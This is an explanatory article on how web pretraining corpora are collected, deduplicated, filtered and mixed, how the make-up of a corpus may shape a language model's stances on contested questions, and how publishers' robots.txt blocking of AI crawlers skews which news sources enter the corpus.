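# How the composition and filtering of pretraining text shape a language model's values

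## How a pretraining corpus is made and what a base model's values are

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Developers train it on trillions of words of existing writing, mostly from the public web, adjusting its internal numbers (the parameters) to improve its predictions. This first and longest stage is called pretraining, and the writing is called the pretraining corpus. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to behave in any particular way towards a user. To make chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers train a base model further on example conversations and on preferences between answers. This stage is called post-training.

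People whose writing is in a pretraining corpus disagree about politics, religion, technology and much else. The share of each view in the corpus depends on who publishes online, which pages a crawler reaches and which of those pages developers discard. Researchers want to know whether the model's answers on contested questions reflect those shares, and how much of any effect remains after post-training.

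### From crawl to corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024) puts it at about 250 billion pages and 11 petabytes, with three to five billion new pages added each month. Few developers publish what they do with this material. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) gives document counts for nearly every data-processing step behind the institute's Olmo 3 models.

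| Step in the Olmo 3 web pipeline | Documents left |
| --- | --- |
| 104 Common Crawl snapshots, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters and language identification | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

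About one crawled document in eighty reached the model, though a large part of the loss consists of copies.

A crawled web page is code that mixes the article with menus, cookie notices and scripts, so the pipeline first extracts the text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that it kept too many menus and too much boilerplate. Models trained on text the researchers extracted themselves scored higher on standard tests than models trained on Common Crawl's version. Their corpus, FineWeb, contains 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

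Next, a small classifier guesses each page's language, and the pipeline keeps pages that score above a threshold, which is 0.65 for English in FineWeb. *CORTEX* (2026) reports that the usual classifier identifies practically all the English and 98.4% of the Chinese in a benchmark of Wikipedia paragraphs. English that differs greatly from encyclopedia prose is harder to identify. Around this point, Olmo 3's developers also applied rules that need little computation, dropping pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, and pages full of symbols or internal repetition.

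Deduplication comes next. To remove exact copies, software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each document and keeps one document per hash. To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues cut each document into overlapping runs of five words, applied 112 hash functions to every run, and recorded each function's smallest value. If two documents share a fraction *s* of their combined runs, each recorded value matches with probability *s*. The team split the 112 values into 14 groups of eight and counted two documents as duplicates if all eight values matched in at least one group. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% for documents that share three-quarters of their combined runs and 5% for documents that share half.

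Removing more duplicates doesn't always make a better model. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all 96 of their snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest, 36 trillion tokens shrank to 4 trillion and the resulting models barely improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine-tenths removed, with more advertisements and strings of keywords. Presumably good pages stay online and reappear in later crawls, so this method deletes them from the older crawls and leaves the pages that didn't last. Penedo and colleagues settled on removing copies only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's developers removed copies across the whole archive and later repeated the pages they rated highly.

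Some of the text that deduplication removes is junk. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small Chinese-English model, notes that one drop-down menu of month names occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl. But deduplication also affects how much weight other texts get, since a newspaper column that hundreds of sites reprint can count hundreds of times if the copies are kept or once if they are removed.

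The last steps are filtering and mixing, which Albalak and colleagues distinguish by how many times a document can appear in the corpus. Filtering either drops a document or keeps one copy, while mixing can include it any whole number of times. Quality filters keep pages that resemble writing judged good for training, and toxicity filters drop pages judged hateful or obscene. For Olmo 3, one classifier sorted the deduplicated web pages into 24 topics, and another ranked the pages within each topic into 20 quality bands. Each of the resulting 480 bins had its own repetition rate. Ettinger and colleagues plot one example in which the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times.

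To choose the proportions of topics, the same team trained many tiny models on different mixes, used a regression to predict how each mix would score on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and code, and took the mix with the best predicted result. This sharply increased the share of science, mathematics and software development. The calculation doesn't consider the opinions in the text, so the share of political or religious writing changes as a side effect of improving test scores. Web pages ended up as 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs as 14%, code as 7%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together as 0.04%.

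### Next-word training and the stages after it

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next at each position in the corpus. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Training changes the parameters to lower the average penalty.

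Suppose an opening recurs in the corpus, and 40% of its continuations are "agree" and 60% are "disagree". A model that gives "agree" the probability *q* has an average loss of −0.4 log *q* − 0.6 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0.4. The objective therefore moves the model towards the frequencies in its corpus, regardless of which answer is true, decent or popular outside the corpus. Few openings recur word for word, so in practice the model has to estimate frequencies from similar passages.

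Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a shorter stage of next-word training on selected text, then used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the total, though this share varies between models. A third stage, of 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger, extended the length of text the models can handle. About 6% of the midtraining text was instructions with their answers and about 8% was written-out reasoning, most of it generated by other language models. A current base model may therefore already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, so a disposition found in it need not come from the web.

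Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied what models learn from text about AI, followed the Olmo 3 recipe by training on 2.1 million example conversations and then on 150,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The full recipe adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct results on tasks with checkable answers.

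### Why a base model has no single opinion

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe another set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network on them without author labels.

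The network then produced articles that contradicted one another, as those in the encyclopedia did. Within an article, it mostly kept to one type of author. 31% of the articles fitted an A-author, 33% fitted a B-author, and the remaining 36% fitted only an author who believes everything. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for A-articles, the network wrote A-statements 89% of the time. It makes little sense to ask which statements this network believes, because it models what each type of author tends to say and uses the text so far to infer which type is writing.

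One formula captures this. Let *x* be a prompt, *y* a possible answer and *i* a community of writers. A model that matched its corpus perfectly would answer

p(y | x) = Σᵢ p(i | x) · pᵢ(y | x)

Here pᵢ(y | x) is how often community *i* gives the answer *y* after *x*, and p(i | x) is the probability that a text beginning with *x* comes from community *i*. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the community's share of the corpus multiplied by how likely its members are to write *x*. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) uses the same equation with "concepts", such as the format of a Wikipedia biography, in place of communities.

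Suppose only two communities in a corpus write about some proposal. Community A supplies 6% of the text and answers "agree" with probability 0.2. Community B supplies 3% and answers "agree" with probability 0.8. If a prompt is equally typical of both, the weights are 6 to 3, or two-thirds and one-third, and the model answers "agree" with probability 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.40. Now suppose the same question appears in a prompt that is eight times as typical of B as of A, perhaps because of its slang or the site it seems to come from. The weights become 6 × 1 to 3 × 8, or 0.2 and 0.8, and the same model answers "agree" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

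The example also shows when the make-up of a corpus matters. Doubling B's share to 6% moves the answer from 0.40 to 0.50 for the neutral prompt, from 0.68 to 0.73 with the eightfold cue, and only from 0.788 to 0.794 with a prompt a hundred times more typical of B. Shares matter most when the prompt leaves open who is speaking, as a bare question from a stranger does. Cues add up quickly, since three sentences that are each independently twice as typical of B already make a factor of eight.

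Real models depart from this ideal. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits its corpus perfectly, but note that test prompts are unusual text that rarely appears in a corpus. The model has to extrapolate on such prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, attributes the method's fragility to this extrapolation, because the predictions inherit the assumptions built into the pretraining mixture.

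The match can also fail in a systematic direction. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven mixes ranging from none to all of the answers coming from one group. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models favoured the majority group by more than its share of the answers. The formula predicts part of this if one looks only at the most likely answer, since a 60% majority wins every time. But the excess remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, though it shrank when the models reasoned before answering. The training sets were small and repetitive, and fine-tuning is a later stage of training, so the result does not apply directly to pretraining. It does make the formula a first approximation, more reliable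 for the direction of an effect than for its size.

### What "values" means and how to measure it

This research can support treating a model's values as dispositions, which are stable tendencies to favour some answers, judgements or actions over others across many prompts. Researchers can measure these tendencies without deciding whether anything in the model resembles conviction. *Value Drifts* (2025), for example, defines a model's value on a topic as the average probabilities, over many questions about it, that the model's written answers support, oppose or stay neutral. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, use "stances" rather than "bias" because many readers take a bias to be something that needs correcting. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, consider it fraught to ascribe values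 to the network itself but reasonable to ascribe them to a character in the text it produces, much as one would to a character in a novel.

A base model's disposition is therefore always relative to a family of prompts, so 0.40 and 0.68 were both correct measurements of the model in the example. Researchers have three main ways to measure a disposition, and each is difficult to use on base models.

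The oldest method is forced choice, in which researchers show the model a survey question with its options and record which one it picks. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave eleven political orientation tests to five base models of the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. On average 42% of the replies were unusable, because base models often continue the text instead of answering. The software that matched replies to options agreed with Rozado's own reading on only 56% of a sample of base-model replies, compared with 93% for chat models. The scores fell near the political centre, which is also where random answers fall, and Rozado called them inconclusive. Even a reliable central score would be ambiguous because, as he notes, strong answers in opposite directions cancel out. A model that reflects a mixture of communities would give such opposing answers.

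Newer base models still have this problem. Liu and colleagues tested their three models before any fine-tuning, and each chose the first option listed on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, so the researchers did not infer any values from the answers.

A second method doesn't require the model to write a reply. The researcher ends the prompt with "Answer:", looks up the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B and so on, and rescales them to add up to one. This always yields a number, which makes the method attractive but also risky. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models. All of them leaned towards the letter A, the small ones very strongly. Once the researchers averaged over all orders of the options, base models of every size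 gave the options almost equal probability on every question.

That evenness is weak evidence about a model's views, because a model that picks A regardless of content will choose every answer equally often once each has been listed as A equally often. Such a model will also appear to resemble whichever social group is most evenly split. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, this explains part of a well-known earlier result, in which base models looked most like lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans.

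A model's answers can still carry some information when it favors one option. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether the base model of OLMo 2 could spot AI-written text. The model answered "AI" for 89% of short chats with the two options in one order and for none with the order reversed. But a fixed bias of this sort shifts the probabilities for all texts alike, so differences in probability between texts can still be meaningful even when the model's top answers are not. Comparing these probabilities within one format is therefore safer than counting top answers. Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version is riskier, because post-training may have changed how the model tends to answer as well as its views. Such biases also persist after post-training. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports extreme biases toward "yes"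 in some current assistants and toward "no" in others.

The third method lets the model write freely, and then a person or a classifier judges whether the passage supports or opposes a position. It suits base models best because they work by continuing text. But the judge can make errors, and the results are still sensitive to the prompt's wording. Ceron and colleagues account for wording by testing many versions of each statement. They took 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites and put each into six forms, including a negation and a reversal of its meaning. They combined each form with 12 different instructions and sampled 30 answers to each of the 72 resulting prompts, for 2,160 answers per statement. A model that agrees with whatever it reads will contradict itself across these versions, which moves its score towards zero.

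Opening the prompt with a transcript of a helpful assistant at work also gets a base model to give usable answers. Marks and colleagues mention a version with fourteen such conversations. Under the mixture formula, though, the transcript is itself a strong cue, so the answers reflect how a helpful assistant would probably talk, judging by the corpus.

None of the methods is good enough to use alone. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), an experiment on the last stretch of pretraining, tested whether models trained on different data differed in sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The ranking of the models flipped depending on whether the researchers scored raw probabilities, probabilities in a chat format, or generated text. The paper therefore makes no claim about sycophancy, which seems right, since an effect of the corpus on values should hold up under more than one way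 of measuring it.

### Audits, correlations and ablations

An audit counts what a corpus contains, or compares a corpus before and after a filter. Audits can be very large and fairly exact, and they establish what a model had the chance to learn. Because they don't examine any model's answers, an audit could show that a filter halves the amount of religious writing, but not whether this changes how the model treats religion.

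Correlational studies compare an audit of a corpus with measurements of a model trained on it. Ceron and colleagues did this for eight policy issues and three families of models whose training data barely overlap, checking whether the models support the same positions as their corpora. A match could mean that the corpus shaped the model, but it could also arise because some positions are more common in written English, in which case any large corpus would show them, and so would a model trained on a different one. Having only three families also makes it hard to separate the effect of the data from the effects of size, design and training method. Language models labelled the documents in this study, so any bias in those models would affect the corpus scores.

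An ablation changes the data and holds the rest fixed, so that a difference in the result can be attributed to the data. The FineWeb experiments are a clear example, although they measured ability, not values. Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters with the same architecture and number of training tokens, varying only the version of the corpus. For each version they trained two models, with different random starting points and different random samples of the text, to make it less likely that they would mistake chance for an effect of the data.

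If an ablation removes one kind of text but keeps the number of tokens the same, it has to add more of every other kind, so it measures the combined effect of the removal and the replacement. Ablations also take a lot of computing. The FineWeb team trained over 70 models, all far smaller than a commercial assistant, and used about 80,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Researchers who want causal evidence about values therefore tend to work with small models, or take a finished model and train it further on a chosen set of documents. An effect found that way may be larger or smaller when the same documents are a tiny fraction of a corpus of several trillion tokens.

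## What web crawls contain and which sites are missing from them

A quality filter can only choose among pages that a crawler has collected. To find out what those pages are, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus by subject and style. They used rules to drop noisy pages and removed duplicates, which reduced the corpus from 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion. They had not yet used a classifier to filter the text for quality.

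### Topics and formats in a cleaned crawl

The team's tool, WebOrganizer, assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or news article. The researchers drew up the categories by reviewing existing web directories, then revised the definitions as they had a large language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, sort sample pages. For instance, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model often had trouble distinguishing the two.

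Running a model of that size over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained two small classifiers to imitate it. For each training page, they gave the large model the web address, the text and the 24 definitions, lettered A to X in random order, and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. The random order guards against a preference for particular letters, which also affects survey questions. The classifiers were trained first on a smaller Llama model's labels for a million pages and then on the large model's labels for 80,000.

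On pages held back for testing, the topic classifier agreed with the large model 93.5% of the time and the format classifier 91.8%. Agreement fell to 87.1% in the worst topic category and 80.5% in the worst format category. These figures leave out the harder pages, on which the large model gave its first choice less than 75% probability (14% of pages for topics and 21% for formats). They also measure agreement with a language model, not with human readers.

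Errors of this size matter little for the large categories but could matter a lot for the small ones. If the classifier mislabeled 1% of the text in personal blogs as Q&A forums, that text would make up more than a quarter of the reported Q&A forum share. The table lists some of the shares.

| Topic | Share of tokens | Format | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | Personal blog | 22.9% |
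| Politics | 7.9% | Product page | 11.5% |
| Finance and business | 7.5% | News article | 9.0% |
| Health | 6.5% | Comment section | 8.3% |
| Literature | 4.9% | Nonfiction writing | 6.6% |
| Religion | 4.8% | Knowledge article | 3.6% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | Academic writing | 2.7% |
| Software development | 2.3% | Q&A forum | 0.8% |

Personal blogs and comment sections together supply 31% of the text, twice as much as news articles, editorials and professional nonfiction combined. So before quality filtering, a lot of the opinion in the corpus comes from people writing without an editor.

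The 7.9% for politics probably understates how much text takes a side on political questions. The category covers social issues, legislation, geopolitics and activism, but each page gets only one topic, so a sermon about abortion has to count as either religion or politics. Views on contested questions also appear on pages about health, crime or family life.

About 18,500 sites contributed more than a thousand documents each to the corpus, and another 14.7 million contributed fewer. Losing one site hardly changes a corpus drawn from so many sites, but losing many similar ones at once could.

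Different cleaning rules would give somewhat different shares. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier to tell whether a passage came from FineWeb, RefinedWeb or Google's older C4 corpus. All three were filtered from Common Crawl using similar rules, yet the classifier was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Part of the difference is layout. When the researchers removed line breaks and list markers, accuracy at distinguishing C4 from FineWeb fell from 87% to 72%. The remaining differences are in vocabulary and content.

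Some developers also add hand-picked sources. RedPajama-1T, an open reproduction of the corpus behind Meta's first Llama model, combines web crawls with Wikipedia, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the code host GitHub and scientific preprints. Wettig and colleagues note that earlier corpora also drew on Reddit and collections of books. These additions are usually small compared with the crawl, but they can matter for rare formats such as the Q&A forum. They also let developers include sites that the crawler missed.

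### How site owners keep crawlers out

Common Crawl captures only part of the web and doesn't try to curate it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found at least 500 characters of usable text in only 58% of the archive's page captures. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared a billion tokens from a 2025 crawl with the million most visited sites. Adult sites were under-represented in the crawl and German pages over-represented, but the mix of subjects and languages was otherwise similar. This comparison is too coarse to show that some newspapers are missing while others are included.

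Newspapers can go missing because a site owner may ask crawlers to stay away. The usual means is robots.txt, a plain-text file at the top level of a site, under a convention that dates from 1994. Each group of lines names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it may or may not fetch:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot is the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training text, and the single slash bars it from the whole site. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file doesn't name, including Common Crawl's CCBot, and these may fetch everything except the drafts folder. A site that blocks only GPTBot therefore remains in Common Crawl and in any corpus developers build from it.

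Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Earlier tests cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that the AI search company Perplexity has used undeclared crawlers to get around it. Blocked text can also enter training data through users' chats. OpenAI uses a separate crawler to fetch pages that ChatGPT users ask about, and many sites that block GPTBot allow this one. If a company then trains on its users' chats, the training data may include text from those pages.

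When a site bars a crawler, later crawls omit the barred pages, but older snapshots still contain them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked individual web addresses in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that were off limits to CCBot by August 2025. A model trained on both old and new snapshots still learns from that text, but not from what those sites have published since they began barring the crawler.

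The losses are also concentrated in the sites that publish most actively. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, audited 14,000 sites behind open corpora in 2024. Within a year, according to the group's summary in FlowingData's *decline in data for ai bots to scrape* (2024), refusals in robots.txt grew to cover about 5% of all tokens in C4 but at least 28% of those from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which crawlers can't easily read, restricted 45% of C4. A site's terms and its robots.txt often contradict each other, as *terms.txt* (2026) notes. The same paper relays the auditors' warning that owners who want to stop commercial training also shut out archives and researchers. Blocking CCBot, for example, has this effect because scholars and AI companies use the same archive.

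### Which sites refuse

In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites. Of these sites, 10.6% barred GPTBot completely, 9.5% barred CCBot, and 4.0% barred Google's search crawler. The rate for GPTBot was 25.2% among the thousand most visited sites. By category, it ranged from 4.0% of shopping sites to over 14% of news and politics sites.

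The researchers added ratings for 3,668 news outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets by hand for political leaning and factual accuracy. Among these outlets, 58.0% of the neutral ones blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of the left-leaning ones and 4.1% of the right-leaning ones. So did 55.4% of those graded high for factual reporting, compared with 8.4% of those graded mixed and 3.7% of those graded low.

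Other studies also show that more accurate news sites are more likely to restrict AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites had rules against at least one of 63 AI crawlers. The share of reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. The gap was narrower for active blocking, with servers at 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites turning away two of Anthropic's crawlers. Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, found that among 9,611 publishers, 47% of highly factual outlets restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of the least factual. Accurate outlets were also much more likely to restrict crawlers for training than crawlers for AI search. An assistant that searches the web may therefore quote newspapers whose recent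 articles were never in its pretraining corpus.

These results depend on someone's judgement of which outlets are neutral or accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti relied on Media Bias/Fact Check, as did Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, so their agreement can't confirm that its ratings are right. Media Bias/Fact Check also rates both leaning and accuracy, and many of the outlets it rates as neutral may be the same ones it rates as accurate.

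Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also use a measure of partisanship that doesn't depend on a rater's opinion of a site's content. It comes from other researchers, who linked half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registrations and scored sites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them. Among the 15,200 scored sites, 18.5% of those with a mixed audience barred GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those shared mainly by Democrats and 7.0% of those shared mainly by Republicans. Partisan sites are again less likely to bar the crawler than sites in the centre, but the difference between left and right disappears. The two measures cover different sets of sites, since this one isn't limited to news. Still, the evidence that partisan sites are more open to crawlers is much stronger than the evidence that right-wing sites are more open than left-wing ones.

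It is less clear why centrist outlets block crawlers more often. Popular sites block more in general, and reputable outlets tend to be more popular. Outlets that sell subscriptions presumably also lose more from free copying than outlets that mainly want to spread a message. The reason hardly matters for the make-up of a corpus, because the text is missing either way.

The most recent count, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), covered the 10,000 most popular sites on November 25, 2026. Among the 6,368 with a readable robots.txt file, 17.8% barred CCBot and 16.8% barred GPTBot. AnswerIndex first published 26.1% and 25.2% because it counted 715 sites that denied access to the file as blocking every crawler. The robots.txt standard lets crawlers treat such sites as having no restrictions. The lists of sites and the denominators differ from those used in 2025,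 so the figures don't show whether blocking has risen since then.

A single publisher's decision can still matter. Fox News began barring eight training crawlers in the six days before that count. Outlets contribute different amounts of text to a corpus, so a refusal by one large conservative publisher may remove more right-leaning text than refusals by many small ones.

### How much FineWeb has changed

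If balanced and accurate outlets withdraw from web crawls, their share of new crawls should fall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this drop by comparing a FineWeb release from 2020 with one from 2025, each with over 170 billion tokens. They don't say what total their percentages are based on, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Source of the text | 2020 | 2025 | Probable base |
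| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlets rated high for factual reporting | 0.46% | 0.26% | All of FineWeb |
| Hyperpartisan right | 19.3% | 24.8% | Text from rated outlets |
| Hyperpartisan left | 18.9% | 22.4% | Text from rated outlets |
| Hyperpartisan sites, by who shares them | 27.7% | 31.0% | Text from sites with an audience score |

The percentages can't all be shares of the same total. If the second and third rows were shares of all FineWeb text, hyperpartisan outlets would have supplied 38% of a general web corpus in 2020, yet politics as a whole makes up only 7.9% of Wettig and colleagues' comparable corpus. Those rows must be shares of something smaller, most likely the text from rated outlets. The 0.46% figure is believable as a share of all FineWeb text, but it is far too low to be a share of the text from rated outlets, since reputable outlets greatly outnumber unreliable ones in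 the ratings.

The paper's discussion gives different figures again. It reports that, from before 2023 to after, the share of hyperpartisan left sites rose by 54.6% and that of hyperpartisan right sites by 43.5%, while the share of balanced sites fell by 11.3%. In the table, by contrast, the right grew faster. All the figures suggest that less text now comes from balanced or accurate sources, but they don't establish the size of the change.

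The effect on a model could be small. If the last row is accurate and the model's answer draws only on sites with an audience score, the mixture formula raises the probability that the model answers "agree" from 0.37 to 0.39. This assumes that the answer is "agree" 80% of the time on hyperpartisan sites and 20% of the time on the others. On most left-right questions, left and right hyperpartisan sites would push the model's answer in opposite directions, making the shift even smaller.

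The timing is consistent with refusals having caused the change, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that they did. In September 2022, before GPTBot existed, sites with balanced and skewed audiences barred CCBot about equally often (2.6% and 3.0%, respectively). But over five years outlets also open, close and change how much they publish, and comparing two releases can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of refusals.

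The same researchers tested whether the refusals had made the corpus less educational and found no decline. They took 10,000 random passages from each FineWeb release since 2015 and scored them from 0 to 5 with the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu. The share of text scoring at least 3 averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% since. This is reassuring about teaching material in English, but it doesn't show whether the news in the corpus has become less accurate. The classifier measures educational value, and news from highly rated outlets is a tiny part of the text.

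### Licensing deals

A newspaper that blocks crawlers may still be used to train the models of a company that pays for it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some outlets, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, let in OpenAI's crawlers while barring others. Deck reports that in May 2026 Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, went further and barred every crawler it hadn't approved. The approved list has more than 60 names, including three OpenAI crawlers, and OpenAI has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with News Corp, Dow Jones's parent company. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites, including Reuters, now bar all crawlers by default.

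These deals make the blocking figures harder to interpret. The *Wall Street Journal* appears open in a count of sites that block GPTBot, although most other AI companies are not allowed to crawl it. Counting sites that block CCBot has the opposite problem, because such a newspaper appears unavailable even though OpenAI may well train its models on it. The deals also widen the gap between open corpora, which researchers can audit, and the private corpora of companies that can afford licences. An audit of FineWeb is therefore probably becoming a weaker guide to what the largest commercial models are trained on.

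A proposal from October 2026 would make it simpler for sites to refuse AI training. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that an Anthropic employee drafted a single robots.txt entry that opts a site out of training by every participating company, and that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have backed it. But the companies have not promised to stop using Common Crawl or buying text from other scrapers, so an owner who wants to keep new pages out of their corpora would also have to block CCBot.

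## How quality filters change the mix of subjects and styles

A cleaned crawl still contains a lot of low-quality text, such as advertising copy and lists of keywords. Developers remove it with quality filters, but the stricter filters also remove a lot of other text. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2025) reports that the filters behind two well-known open corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, discard about 90% of the data. When so little text remains, the make-up of the corpus depends heavily on the kinds of writing the filter scores highly.

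### Rules about punctuation and layout

The simplest filters are lists of rules. Google's C4 corpus used one of the best-known lists, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). The software kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. It dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences, a curly bracket (a sign of computer code), the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or any word from a list of obscenities.

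These rules define good writing as prose in complete, punctuated sentences. They mostly don't depend on the subject, but they remove more text from some kinds of writing than others. A newspaper column stays almost intact, while a chat between people who leave out full stops loses most of its lines.

Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules one at a time while building FineWeb. The punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the tokens and gave the largest gain of any single rule on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the likeliest ending to a short passage. The other rules combined gave a larger gain and removed only 7%, so the team kept those and looked for a milder punctuation rule. They compared more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of the same 2013 snapshot, looking for values that were much more common in the worse one. The resulting rule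 drops pages where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, which removes 10% of the tokens.

A source can also be missing for reasons unrelated to quality. RefinedWeb, a later corpus built with similar rules, leaves out Wikipedia and the preprint site arXiv because its developers expected users to add such sources separately (*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, 2023).

### Resemblance to a reference text

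A second approach starts from writing that the developers already trust. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier for GPT-3 to distinguish a reference collection from raw Common Crawl. The reference collection combined Wikipedia, books and WebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points from other users. Writing therefore counts as good if it resembles an encyclopedia, a book or the pages Reddit users thought worth sharing.

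The GPT-3 filter had a random element so that some unusual pages would get through. A page with score *s*, between 0 and 1, was kept if a random draw from a Pareto distribution exceeded 1 − *s*. With OpenAI's settings, the probability of keeping a page was (2 − *s*)⁻⁹, which is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0. A fairly small difference in style can therefore greatly change how much of a community's writing remains.

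The developers of the Pile, an open corpus, copied this method but used a less strict setting, which kept 24% of the text. OpenAI's setting would have kept 6%. *The Pile* (2021) states that the developers chose the setting that left them with the amount of text they needed.

Another way to measure resemblance is perplexity, the exponential of the average next-word penalty. If a model trained on Wikipedia gives a page low perplexity, the page reads like Wikipedia. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained a small language model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages and used it to score web pages in that language. They sorted each language's pages by score into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail.

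News and other well-written prose ended up in the head. The tail contained keyword lists, but also conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. Wenzek and colleagues recognised that some of this was good text and removed none of it. Other corpora, such as CC-100, keep only low-perplexity text. This discards some good text but has a real benefit, since word representations learned from the English head scored 77.9 on a test of analogies, compared with 62.0 for those learned from the tail.

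Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that an ideal classifier of the kind used for GPT-3 ranks a page by how common such pages are in the reference text, divided by how common they are in the crawl. The highest-ranked pages are therefore not necessarily the ones most like the reference text. Suppose recipes make up 10% of the reference text and 5% of the crawl, while physics derivations make up 1% and 0.1%. Derivations score 10 and recipes score 2, even though the reference text contains ten times as many recipes.

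Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections, using several reference sets. Scores on a school science test generally rose as the filter became stricter. But most of the models eventually got worse at predicting the reference text, and with two of the reference sets the strictest selections did worse than no filtering. They conclude that the filter works mainly by removing text that is typical of the crawl. If so, filtering reduces the share of everyday web writing even when the reference text includes plenty of it.

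### Educational value and assistant-like answers

The filter behind FineWeb-Edu replaces the reference text with a written standard. Penedo and colleagues asked a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching. The prompt tells the model to award points one at a time. A page earns the first point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, the third if it is coherent and introduces "key concepts relevant to school curricula", and the fifth if it is perfectly suited to teaching children. The team aimed the prompt at school level so that the highest grades wouldn't go to technical abstracts.

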